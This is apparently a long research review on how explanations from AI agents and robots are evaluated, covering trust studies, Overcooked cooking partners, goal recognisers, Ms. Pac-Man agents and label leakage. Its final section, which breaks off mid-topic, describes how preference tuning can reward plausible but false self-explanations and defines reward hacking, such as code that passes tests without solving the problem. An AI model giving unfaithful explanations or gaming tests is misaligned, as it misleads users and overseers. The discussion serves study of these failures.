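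Excluding people based on their answers on an outcome can create a difference between groups that had none. Suppose two groups of five both have trust scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, so the median is 3 in each. If the rule removes a 2 and a 3 from one group and both 4s from the other, the medians become 4 and 3. The contrastive and full groups were almost equal in size after the exclusions, so the rule probably didn't remove many more people from one than from the other, but it may have removed different kinds of people from each. A second analysis that included the 27 would show how much the result depends on them.

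The materials also contain an error. In scenarios 5 and 6, the drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanations give its task as guiding a rescuer. Software selected the reasons and a person then put them into English, so the error could have entered at either stage. Participants who noticed it had grounds to trust the drone less. The contrastive explanations avoided the error because they left the task out. The error could therefore explain some of the difference in trust in the drone, but not in the pancake robot.

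Even if contrastive explanations increase trust, the study can't show which of their features is responsible. Every full explanation stated at least one goal, and no contrastive explanation did. People therefore trusted the systems more when the explanation left out goals, but those explanations were also shorter and contained fewer beliefs.

### When is more trust better?

Winikoff treats higher trust as a good result because the systems were trustworthy. They acted correctly in every scenario, so the study had no case in which less trust would have been better.

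Suppose the pancake robot had overlooked a mixer in the cupboard. It would still have mixed the ingredients by hand and explained that it had no mixer. The explanation would be faithful to the robot's belief, but the belief would be false. A participant who didn't know about the mixer would presumably have trusted the robot just as much. To test whether an explanation helps people trust a system at the right times, researchers need a system that is sometimes wrong.

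High trust can be unwarranted even when every action is correct. In one questionnaire item, participants rated their agreement that they could count on the system to be correct all the time. Three short descriptions of correct actions are very little evidence for that, so an explanation that made people agree more strongly might have made their judgment worse.

### What a no-explanation group adds

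Comparing two explanations shows which one works better, but not whether either helps. For both systems in Winikoff's study, median trust was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Without the third group, this difference would not have shown whether contrastive explanations build trust, because it could arise if both kinds of explanation raised trust, if both lowered it, or if one raised it and the other lowered it.

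The no-explanation group's medians were 0.17 lower than those for contrastive explanations and 0.33 higher than those for full explanations. If these figures were exact, two-thirds of the advantage of contrastive over full explanations would come from the harm done by full ones. Neither difference from the no-explanation group was significant, and groups of 35 are too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, the study gives a designer little reason to expect that adding either kind of explanation would increase trust.

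Including a group that receives no explanation also usefully limits what researchers can measure. This group can't rate an explanation's quality or level of detail, so researchers have to compare the groups on questions about the system, such as how much people trust it, whether they think it acted correctly, and how well they can predict what it will do next or work with it. These questions cover most of what matters about an explanation's usefulness.

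In Winikoff's study, only people who had received an explanation rated the statement "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision", although anyone who had read the scenario could have done so. The study therefore can't show whether either kind of explanation made people feel they understood the systems better than they would have without one.

The group has to lack the information that the explanation is meant to provide, and in this study it often didn't. Everyone read in the description of scenario 2 that the robot had no mixer, and the contrastive explanation then gave the missing mixer as the reason. An explanation that adds so little is unlikely to do better than no explanation. A fairer test would give such facts only in the explanation.

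People who receive no explanation also have less to read, so any difference might come from the amount of text rather than its content. To check this, another group could read a sentence that only restates the action, like the baseline in Kopecka, Such and Luck's survey of household robots. If that sentence changed trust as much as a real explanation did, the effect would not depend on the reasons given.

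None of Winikoff's participants had to use an explanation for anything. In a study of self-driving cars that Winikoff cites, Omeiza and colleagues did ask people to assign accountability for a collision or near miss. Compared with ordinary "why" explanations, contrastive explanations made people significantly better at this task but did not significantly improve their understanding. Other researchers have had people play a cooking game with an artificial partner, and measured both their trust in the partner and the team's performance.

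## A cooking partner and a goal recogniser: what people do after an explanation

In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) tested what they call "intention-based explanations" on people playing the cooking game Overcooked with an artificial partner. They expected players who could see their partner's intentions to trust it more and score higher. The players trusted it more but did not score higher. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues later used the same game to score policy graphs without human players.

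### Sixty players and a partner with visible intentions

Sixty people aged 20 to 35 each controlled one cook, while a simple planning program controlled the other. After three practice games, they played five blocks of ten 50-second games, trying to complete as many recipes as they could. Each block used the same ten kitchens, rotated or flipped so that players couldn't rely on a memorised layout. Half the players saw the ordinary game, while the other half also saw their partner's intentions.

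The display followed the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie's model of three levels of intention. A distal intention is the overall goal, such as making a soup with two onions and a tomato. A proximal intention is the next step towards that goal, such as fetching the tomato. A motor intention is a movement, such as a step to the left. The motor level gives almost no purpose for the partner's actions, since it only shows the player where the partner will move next. The display appeared during the game, whereas the robots in the surveys explained themselves after they had acted.

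The table compares the players who saw the intentions with those who did not. The first four measures come from a questionnaire at the end.

| Measure | Players who saw the intentions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the partner | Higher | 0.028 |
| Partner's perceived contribution | Higher | 0.019 |
| Perceived fluency of the teamwork | Higher, but not significantly | 0.056 |
| Quality of the working relationship | No significant difference | Above 0.05 |
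| Score | No significant difference | 0.370 |
| Key presses | Fewer | 0.046 |

A common correction for testing four questionnaire scales would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125, and neither the trust result nor the perceived contribution result would meet it. However, the same researchers found higher trust again with new players, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the trust result. The evidence on key presses is weaker because the researchers had not predicted the difference, which they found in an exploratory analysis.

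The scores don't show that the two groups did equally well, either. With 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in score, and the informed players' scores were, if anything, slightly lower.

### Less effort, misplaced deference or nothing to gain

Le Guillou and colleagues suggest that the informed players worked more efficiently. These players pressed fewer keys but did about as many of the actions that produce soup, such as picking up ingredients and delivering dishes. The key presses they saved must have been mostly movements. Someone who can see where their partner is heading may avoid collisions and wasted trips, which would be a benefit even if the score stayed the same.

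But key presses are a poor measure of effort. Reading a display during a 50-second game takes attention, so the informed players may have worked harder overall. *NestRL* (2026), another Overcooked study, had players rate mental demand, effort and frustration after each round. The same questions would have been useful here.

A less favourable reading is that the display led people to defer to a partner that didn't deserve it. Players who credited the partner with more of the work tended to score lower, and those who did more themselves tended to score higher. Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that acting alone worked better than coordinating in these kitchens. But they doubt that the informed players just sat back, because the partner's actual share of the productive actions changed less than its perceived share.

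A second experiment in Berberian, Le Guillou and Pagliari's *Communicating AI intentions to boost Human AI cooperation* supports the idea of misplaced deference more strongly. In this one, 68 new players could also hand items to the partner. Those who saw the partner's intentions devoted a larger share of their actions to handing things over (p = 0.003) and trusted the partner more (p = 0.047). But they scored significantly worse, even though the explanations were faithful, since they came from the program that controlled the partner.

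Berberian and colleagues blame the partner, which played so poorly that leaving work to it was bound to lose points. They find it remarkable that people cooperated with it anyway. On this reading, the explanations did help people coordinate with the partner, but coordinating brought no benefit.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some evidence for this in other kitchens. In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 87 people played Overcooked with trained agents. One group saw a forecast of the partner's next three moves, drawn as arrows on the floor. Another saw random arrows, and a third saw none. The real forecasts raised scores in four of the five kitchens. In the fifth, one player could fill the pots and the other could serve, so their paths hardly crossed. Random arrows didn't help in any kitchen, so the benefit came from the information and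 not from having something extra to look at.

Players who saw the real forecasts scored higher but were no more satisfied with the partner than other players were, which is the reverse of what Le Guillou and colleagues found. The arrows also showed only movements, not goals. The abstract of Le Guillou's doctoral thesis at Aix-Marseille Université, *Explicabilité de l'agent artificiel* (2023), describes an experiment that fits this. When players saw only the partner's proximal or motor intentions, they still leaned towards cooperation, but the gain in trust and the loss in performance both disappeared. Perhaps knowing a partner's overall goal makes people trust it, while knowing its next move helps them work with it. Testing this would require a group that sees only the goal.

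In another experiment in the thesis, when the partner played better, showing its intentions had less effect on both what players did and how they felt. This suggests that a weak partner was not the only obstacle, because if it had been, a better partner should have made the explanations more useful.

### Measurements that would separate the readings

Very different kinds of teamwork can produce the same score, so the score can't answer the question. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people took over more of the deliveries from their artificial partner, but the team's performance didn't visibly change.

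Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured cooperation directly. They counted the times one player's action made the other's possible and the item ended up in a soup, as when one puts an onion on the counter and the other cooks it. The correlation between this count and the score was 0.81 in a kitchen where neither player could make soup alone, but only 0.19 in a kitchen where either player could do everything. In the second kitchen, the trained agents also failed to take up between 70% and 98% of the exchanges that people started. The same count would show whether the players in Berberian's second experiment lost points because the partner left their ingredients on the counter.

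To separate the three readings, researchers could vary the quality of the partner's plans and record how players respond when it announces a wasteful one, such as fetching a fourth onion for a full pot. A second test would use a capable partner in a kitchen where both cooks have to contribute. The table shows what each reading predicts for players who can see the partner's intentions, compared with players who can't.

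| Reading | When the partner announces a wasteful plan | With a capable partner, when both have to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Less effort for the same result | They work around it more often | Similar score with fewer key presses and a lower rated workload |
| Misplaced deference | They go along with it more often | The score may rise, because going along is now the right choice |
| Nothing to gain from coordinating | They carry on by themselves, as the others do | The score rises |

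The wasteful plans matter most because a fair test of cooperation, like one of trust in the pancake robot, needs a partner that is sometimes wrong. If the partner always performs poorly, any cooperation with it looks like a mistake.

### Feeling in control

The same researchers have also studied whether explanations affect the sense of agency. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, defines this as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Haggard distinguishes this experience from who actually did what.

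In a third experiment by Berberian and colleagues, 100 people played Overcooked and rated after each game how much control they had and how responsible they felt for the result. Both cooks could reach every ingredient in half the games, but in the rest only the player could reach some of them, so the team could not succeed without the player. In those games, people who saw the partner's intentions felt more responsible. They also felt more in control when a game went well and less in control when the teamwork was not fluid.

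The researchers take this to mean that the explanations made people's sense of control more reliable. That would be valuable, since people who can tell they are losing control have a chance to intervene. But a game can go well because the partner did most of the work, so success is a poor measure of whether the player was in control. The player's share of the productive actions would be a better measure.

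In *Overcooked* the player at least controls one of the cooks. *Aligning Minds and Machines* reports a similar experiment in a simulated self-driving car. Automation reduced people's feeling of control, and explanations partly restored it, especially those that combined proximal and distal reasons. Explanations restored less when people had said what they wanted and the outcome was different. But an explanation doesn't give a passenger any more influence over where the car goes. If it makes the passenger feel more in control, that feeling has become less accurate, even though a questionnaire would record an improvement.

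### When the stated goal is wrong

The cook displayed its own intentions, but an observer of an unfamiliar agent has to infer the agent's goals and may get them wrong, as the policy graph probably did with the braking car. da Silva Ferreira, Zukerman and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when goals are inferred this way, in *Generating Impact and Critique Explanations of Predictions made by a Goal Recognizer*. A goal recogniser is a program that infers an agent's goal from its actions. The one in this study tracked three planetary rovers and estimated which of six missions they were on. Each mission required rock or soil samples from particular places.

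In one scenario, the recogniser gave missions 2 and 6 the highest probabilities, 23.7% and 22.5%. The researchers wrote two kinds of explanation for such predictions. An impact explanation gives the most likely missions and the actions that did most to raise their probabilities, here a rover's drive from waypoint 5 to waypoint 2. A critique explanation adds any evidence that conflicts with the prediction, here that a rover's later drive to waypoint 3 was no use for mission 2 or 6, whereas every action so far was useful for missions 1 and 4.

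The study had 141 valid responses. One group of 47 people read impact explanations, another of 46 read critiques, and a third of 48 read both, one after the other. Everyone worked through three scenarios, each with two correct missions. The recogniser favoured both correct missions in one scenario, one of them in another and neither in the third. Participants rated the likelihood of every mission from 1 to 7 before and after seeing the prediction, and again after each explanation.

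The table gives the results for the 48 people who read both kinds of explanation. The last two columns show how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that each explanation had helped them judge how likely the missions were.

| Recogniser's prediction | Likelihood given to the correct missions: prediction only | After impact explanation | After critique | Impact "helped me assess" | Critique "helped me assess" |
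|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.43 | 5.67 | 5.80 | 4.96 | 5.08 |
| Partly correct | 4.90 | 5.12 | 5.26 | 4.65 | 5.52 |
| Wrong | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |

When the prediction was correct or partly correct, critiques significantly raised the likelihood that people gave to the correct missions, compared with the prediction alone. Critiques made no significant improvement when the prediction was wrong, which is when people most needed them. The group that read only critiques gave the correct missions an average of 4.23 both before and after reading them. Critiques also did not significantly lower the likelihood that people gave to incorrect missions in any scenario.

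Yet people thought the critiques had helped. After a wrong prediction, they rated critiques almost a point higher than impact explanations for assessing the missions. They also liked critiques more and found them more complete and more useful for understanding the recogniser's reasoning and judging when to trust it. The only rating that did not differ significantly was whether the explanation contained misleading or irrelevant information. The preference was much clearer among people who saw both kinds than between groups who saw one each, as in Winikoff's study of pancake robots and drones. da Silva Ferreira and colleagues conclude that their result calls into question evaluations that rely on such ratings without measuring performance.

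It is less certain why people kept to the wrong prediction. They may have deferred to the recogniser, but the researchers also suggest that the critiques may have been too mild or the participants not engaged enough. The last possibility has some support, because each extra minute people spent on a critique was associated with a rise of about 0.2 points in the likelihood they gave to the correct missions. But more careful people may both read longer and judge better, so this doesn't show that making everyone read longer would help. The ratings participants gave before they saw any prediction could help test for deference. If people favoured the correct missions at first but abandoned them after seeing the recogniser's answer, the prediction itself would have misled them, and the critique would have failed to correct the error.

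### Understanding or persuasion?

A change in behaviour is harder to interpret when the explanation is meant to produce it. In *Reason Explanation for Encouraging Behaviour Change Intention*, Abdulrahman, Richards and Bilgin (2021) tested a virtual adviser called Sarah, who advised 91 university students to reduce study stress by joining a study group, exercising and meeting new people. Sarah explained each recommendation by citing the student's own beliefs, goals or both, which the cooking partner's explanations did not do.

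Students rated how often they intended to do each activity, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), before the conversation, straight after it and three weeks later. About half of them completed the last survey. The table gives the averages for joining a study group before and straight after the conversation.

| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 2.18 | 2.70 |
| Goal | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Belief and goal | 2.29 | 2.46 |

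The rise was significant for the first two groups but not for the third. For the other two activities, it was significant in all three groups. The change in intentions did not differ significantly between groups for any activity, so the study gives no general reason to prefer beliefs to goals. It also can't show that the explanations had any effect, because every student received one.

Even with a group that received no explanation, the study would measure persuasion. Abdulrahman and colleagues say they are looking for explanations that could persuade people to adopt healthier behaviour, which is a reasonable aim for a health adviser. But a student could decide to join a study group because Sarah seemed trustworthy, without understanding why the advice suited them. Consistent with this, students who trusted Sarah more were more likely to raise their intentions to exercise and to meet new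 people. A false but appealing explanation could have had the same effect.

Understanding could even lower a student's intention to follow the advice. Suppose Sarah recommends a study group because the student wants better marks. The student realises from this explanation that Sarah doesn't know their last group spent its meetings chatting. The student has understood the explanation well and has good reason to reject the advice, but this would count as a failure in the study. To test understanding, a researcher would instead ask students what Sarah would recommend to someone with different beliefs or goals, and check their answers against the rules Sarah's program follows.

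## Ms. Pac-Man agents: whether people learn the agent's goal

To check whether people understand an agent's goal, researchers need an agent whose goal they already know. Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal. They then asked 100 people to work out an agent's goal from explanations, a task they call goal identification in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning is trial-and-error training with rewards.) People chose the right goal more than half the time with only one of the four kinds of explanation, and they were often confident when they were wrong.

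### Four agents with known rewards

In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can eat them while they are blue. The four agents played the same game but earned different rewards in training.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
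| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

The last agent did best by dying quickly. The researchers included it to see whether people would recognise an irrational goal as readily as a sensible one.

The rewards also serve as the correct answers about the agents' goals, but an agent can learn something other than what its reward was meant to teach, as the CoinRun agents did when they ignored the coin. Towers and colleagues noticed that their own agents occasionally made moves that didn't suit their goals.

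Each question showed a moment from a game and an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and participants picked one of the four goals. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Accuracy | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | What the agent did from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
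| Next move | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| Heat map | The parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 5 |

A random guesser would be right 25% of the time and would have about a 5% chance of getting at least three of four right. People clearly did better than chance only with the video.

The study had no group without an explanation, but the next-move sentence is close to a no-explanation baseline. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends such a baseline for every study and suggests that a plain description of the next action could sometimes serve as one. Compared with the next-move sentence, the video raised accuracy by 24 percentage points and the reward forecast raised it by 6, while the heat map lowered it by 6.

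Accuracy differed greatly between goals. With the video, people recognised the agent that hunted pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but they mistook the dot-eating agent for a pill-and-ghost hunter slightly more often than they identified it correctly. With the reward forecast, they identified the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time and did little better than chance on the others. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it by looking for a minus sign.

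When people saw the heat map, their most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that a heat map only works if the features people think matter for a given goal are the ones the agent's neural network uses. Someone who sees a bright patch over some dots will naturally think the goal is to eat them, but the network may be using the dots for something else.

### Confidence, ratings and accuracy

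Participants said how confident they were in each answer. They also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal and how easy it made identifying the goal.

| Explanation | Answers given confidently | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unconfident | Understanding | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 68% | 57% | 38% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Next move | 55% | 28% | 33% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
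| Heat map | 47% | 24% | 18% | 3.23 | 2.72 |
| Reward forecast | 45% | 37% | 35% | 3.01 | 2.61 |

People's confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right only with the video. With the next-move sentence, more confident answers were slightly less accurate, and very confident ones were right only 21% of the time. But there were only 48 very confident answers, and accuracy was almost the same at the three middle levels of confidence, so it is safer to conclude that confidence was unrelated to accuracy. The overconfidence is clearer, because people were confident in more than half of their next-move answers and nearly three-quarters of those were wrong.

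The ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the next-move sentence almost as helpful as the video for understanding the goal, but they identified the goal correctly far less often with the sentence. They rated the reward forecast lowest, so a designer who relied on ratings would have rejected it first, even though it produced the second-highest accuracy.

Towers and colleagues also found no correlation between these ratings and accuracy among people using the same kind of explanation. This result is less certain. Each person answered only four questions per explanation, so luck strongly affected individual scores, which would hide a modest correlation. The survey also had no attention checks after the introductory questions, and several participants said they found it confusing.

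In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each person more questions, and their results suggest when ratings become uninformative. They had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. The AI decided based on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map marked that stretch. For some participants, the researchers shifted the heat map so that it covered only part of that stretch.

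| Overlap with the right stretch | Prediction accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Ratings of the explanation correlated with accuracy only when the heat map was fully correct, and the correlation was weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43). When the overlap was 70% or 55%, people predicted little better than chance, yet about four in ten agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The ratings were therefore least informative when the explanation was wrong, and designers most need a warning in those cases.

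### "It is trying to lose a life"

Each goal was the right answer 100 times, but people who saw only the next move chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times and "lose a life" 86 times. Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to stay alive or eat than trying to die.

There is a good reason why they might. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) describes a theory in which people infer goals by inverse planning. They assume that the agent plans rationally and ask which goal would make sense of what it did. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) writes the inference as

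P(G | Obs) = α × P(Obs | G) × P(G)

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought goal G was beforehand, P(Obs | G) is how likely the observed actions are if the agent has that goal, and α scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent's goal is to lose a life. The agent would move towards a ghost with probability 0.9 if that were its goal, and 0.2 if it had another goal. After the observer sees one such move, the probability that the agent is trying to lose a life rises to only 8%. It reaches 29% after a second move and 65% after a third. A sentence about one move would therefore leave this observer unconvinced, but a video showing several such moves might change their mind.

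The observer may also attribute the moves to incompetence. If a clumsy agent with a sensible goal would move towards the ghost half the time, three such moves raise the probability that the agent's goal is "lose a life" to only 11%.

The survey gives this account limited support. With the next-move sentence, people chose "eat energy pills and ghosts" even less often than "lose a life", although eating pills and ghosts is not an irrational goal. With the video, they identified the agent trying to lose a life about 45% of the time, slightly more often than the dot-eater. But the survey made the irrational goal easier to accept by listing it, and an engineer puzzled by a real agent has no such list. An observer who gave that goal a 25% probability because it was one of four options would raise it to 60% after seeing a single move towards a ghost.

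If people do resist unexpected goals, stating one may not be enough, since a reader can conclude that the explanation is faulty. Evidence against the goal they expect would help, such as several cases where the agent passed an open escape route and went towards the ghost. People may also decide that an agent has no goal. According to *Grounding Insight* (2026), observers often mistake a learning agent's exploration for randomness or "goallessness".

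Whoever writes the explanation can make the same mistake. A policy graph can attribute only goals that someone has proposed, and few people would propose dying as a goal. Language models also tend to attribute the expected goal. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4, an older model, explained the behaviour of agents in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. Some agents explored every room before they helped anyone. When such an agent made a move that would also have suited a rescuer, GPT-4 explained the move as part of a rescue. It identified the agent's actual strategy in none of 20 cases when given a sample of the agent's past situations and actions, but in 90% of cases when given the rules behind the move instead, taken from a decision tree that imitated the agent.

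Tests should therefore include agents with unexpected goals. If every agent in a study pursues the goal people would have guessed, participants can score well without learning anything from the explanations.

### Prediction and preference in the same people

Zhang and colleagues then tested the explanations on 29 people. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Later they said which explanation in a pair was more helpful, for several pairs. The explanations describe what the agent is pursuing, such as an unexplored room, so this study comes closer to testing intention-based explanations than the Ms. Pac-Man survey does.

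Explanations based on decision rules multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 4 compared with no explanation, and by about 14 compared with explanations based on samples of behaviour. For someone with a 50% chance of being right without an explanation, these ratios imply an 80% chance with rule-based explanations and a 22% chance with sample-based ones. Zhang and colleagues don't report a direct test of whether sample-based explanations were worse than none, but that result would not be surprising, since those explanations often named the wrong strategy.

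Yet people had no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some acknowledged that an explanation didn't match the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much, because it could have been true of a different agent. They also preferred explanations written by a human expert to those based on decision rules, although they predicted about equally well with both. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to mark false statements, their marks were not significantly related to which statements were false.

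Extra information doesn't always help people predict what an agent will do, either. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) found that people given two kinds of explanation together sometimes predicted an agent's next action worse than every other group.

Preference and performance can also agree, as they did in the second of two studies in which Boggess and colleagues tested their explanations for teams of agents. In the first study, 20 people answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate flowchart for each agent. Of seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries, even though participants had learned their scores before giving the ratings. The researchers suggest that people liked the familiar look of flowcharts.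 With 20 participants, the study could also have missed small differences in ratings. The second study tested written answers to questions such as "why not?" on 21 people, and accuracy and all seven ratings improved.

The clearest conflict comes from a larger experiment with a simulated self-driving car. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), 231 people each received the car's decision rules in one of four formats with the same content: a decision tree, a paragraph of text, a simplified text or a computer program. Participants watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next, first without the rules and then with them.

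People rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. But people given the tree got an estimated 1.3 more predictions right, out of four, than people given the simplified text. The tree's advantage was smaller among people with little computer science experience, so the best format depends partly on the reader.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also combined accuracy and confidence in a single score:

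score = Σ (c_after × δ_after) − Σ (c_before × δ_before)

For each prediction, δ is +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. This penalises people for being confidently wrong, but it can also obscure what they learned. Someone who gets all four predictions wrong with full confidence, and then gets all four wrong again with a confidence of 0.2, scores −0.8 − (−4) = 3.2. Someone who goes from two right to four right with a steady confidence of 0.6 scores only 2.4. The first person has learned to doubt their predictions, which is valuable, but still can't predict the car. Studies should therefore report accuracy separately, as Tambwekar and Gombolay did.

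### When the explanation contains the answer

None of the four Ms. Pac-Man methods includes the agent's goal, so participants had to infer it. An intention-based explanation would include it, for example "It turned left to get away from the ghost, because it is trying to survive." Asking participants to pick the goal from a list after they read this would test only their reading comprehension.

Suppose a method names the right goal in 80 of 100 explanations. Attentive readers would score 80%, well above the video's 53%, but their score would only reflect the method's own accuracy, which researchers could calculate without participants.

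The problem is worse when nobody knows what the agent was trained to do, as with the recorded drives in nuScenes. If the researchers take the correct answers from the same method that generated the explanations, readers can score 100% even if every stated goal is false.

Researchers who study language models call a similar problem label leakage. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. They don't consider this a fault in the explanations, but it makes a prediction test hard to interpret. To address this, they divide the cases by whether an observer could get the answer from the explanation alone, measure how much the explanation improves prediction in each group, and average the two results.

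This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations reveal the answer and raise accuracy from 60% to 100%, while the other 10 don't help. The overall gain is 36 percentage points and the adjusted gain is 20, although the explanations helped only by revealing the answer. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) questions this averaging for much the same reason. In its own method, "student" models learn from explanations but are tested without them.

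Gyevnar and Towers recognise the problem for agents. They propose several tests with right answers and note that some explanations would defeat the purpose of some tests. The table gives an example for each.

| Test | Question | Explanation that gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | What will the agent do now? | "It will turn left." |
| Overall goal | What is it trying to achieve? | "It is trying to survive." |
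| Next subgoal | What is it trying to do in the next few moves? | "It is going to the energy pill." |
| Counterfactual | What change would make it turn right? | "It would have turned right if the ghost had been on the left." |

Researchers can still use the other three tests on an explanation that states only the overall goal. The subgoal test is the hardest to score, because researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true subgoal and may have to label subgoals by hand.

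### Testing an explanation that states a goal

The explanation "It is trying to survive" doesn't specify which way the agent will turn in a new situation, so a reader has to infer it. Suppose the agent is next to an energy pill with no ghost nearby. An agent rewarded for eating pills should eat it at once, whereas one trying to survive may do better to save it until a ghost approaches. Researchers can put the agent in this position and compare readers' predictions with its actual move, which doesn't depend on the explanation. As with the car that seemed to obey red lights, the test can reveal a false goal only where the true goal leads to a different move.

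The explanation must not describe the situation in the test. For their "why not" questions, Boggess and colleagues explained a failed task on one map and asked for a prediction on another. Baer and colleagues kept the heat map on the screen, but it showed only where to look, not whether there was a peak or a valley there.

Good predictions don't prove that someone has understood the agent's goal. Of the 23 people in Baer and colleagues' study who got at least 80% right with fully correct heat maps, 9 described the AI's rule wrongly and 2 reported no pattern. They may have understood more than they could put into words. But someone could also predict a Ms. Pac-Man agent's moves well by learning that it turns away from ghosts, without knowing why. Asking for predictions about blue ghosts would reveal this, because they are harmless and an agent whose only goal is to survive has no need to avoid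 them.

Researchers can also test whether people notice when the stated goal is wrong. They could show clips of an agent with a stated goal that is true in half the trials, and ask whether it is correct. Without the clips, participants could judge only how plausible the goal sounds. Researchers should also count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected goals separately. Someone who accepts 90% of the true goals may look accurate, but if they also accept 80% of the false ones, they are right only 55% of the time overall.

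The agent that tries to lose a life would be especially useful for this test. Some participants could read the plausible but false explanation that it is trying to survive, while others read the true but strange one that it is trying to lose a life. If people accept the false goal more often than the true one after watching the same clips, they are judging the explanation by its plausibility rather than by what the agent does.

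## Language models: what happens when explanations are trained on ratings

Researchers use ratings to measure explanations, but developers of language models also use them to train the models. This matters for self-explanations, the reasons a model gives for its own answers or actions. If people rate a stated goal by how plausible it sounds, training on their ratings will produce plausible goals, whether or not the model pursued them.

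### From people's choices to a reward

In preference tuning, people choose which of two outputs they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that scores outputs, to these choices. Finally, they train the language model to write outputs that score highly.

As *RewardExplainer* (2026) explains, the usual training data for a reward model consists of prompts, each with a preferred and an unpreferred response. The standard way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

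P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that someone prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation, so if people chose A in 73 of 100 comparisons, its score for A should end up about one point above its score for B. Only the difference matters, so scores of −8 and −9 would predict the same choices. A high score therefore means people would prefer a response to the alternatives, all of which may be poor.

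Developers can use the scores in several ways. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N drafts and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the other less likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, and those with high scores become more likely.

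### A cause that raters can't see

A reward model receives the prompt and the response, but not the process that produced the response. Suppose a household robot takes the long way round a kitchen counter to stay near its charger. Raters watch a clip that shows the charger beside the long route and a hot stove beside the short one, and then compare explanations of the robot's behavior.

| Explanation | True? | Reward | Chance that a rater prefers it to the first |
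|---|---|---|---|
| "I went the long way to stay near the charger." | Yes | 1 | – |
| "I went the long way to stay clear of the stove." | No | 1 | 50% |
| "I went the long way so that you could cook safely and in peace." | No | 2 | 73% |

The first two explanations read alike and both fit the clip, so they get the same reward. The third is more appealing and gets a higher one. If the robot had been avoiding the stove, the second explanation would have been true and the first false, but all the rewards would have stayed the same.

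Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. Suppose the robot's language model writes the true explanation in 90% of its drafts and the third, false one in 10%. If a program picks the higher-scoring of two drafts, users will see the false explanation 19% of the time. If it picks the highest-scoring of 16, they will see it 81% of the time.

Raters catch some false explanations. If the robot claimed that the short route was blocked and the clip showed it was clear, raters would give the explanation a lower rating, and tuning would make such explanations rarer. Tuning can therefore remove the errors that raters notice while leaving or encouraging the ones they don't. A false goal is easy to miss because a clip shows where the robot went but not why it went there.

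### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training accident at Google. The company had a penalty for taking shortcuts and mistakenly applied it to a model's written reasoning, the text the model produces before it answers. Taking a shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

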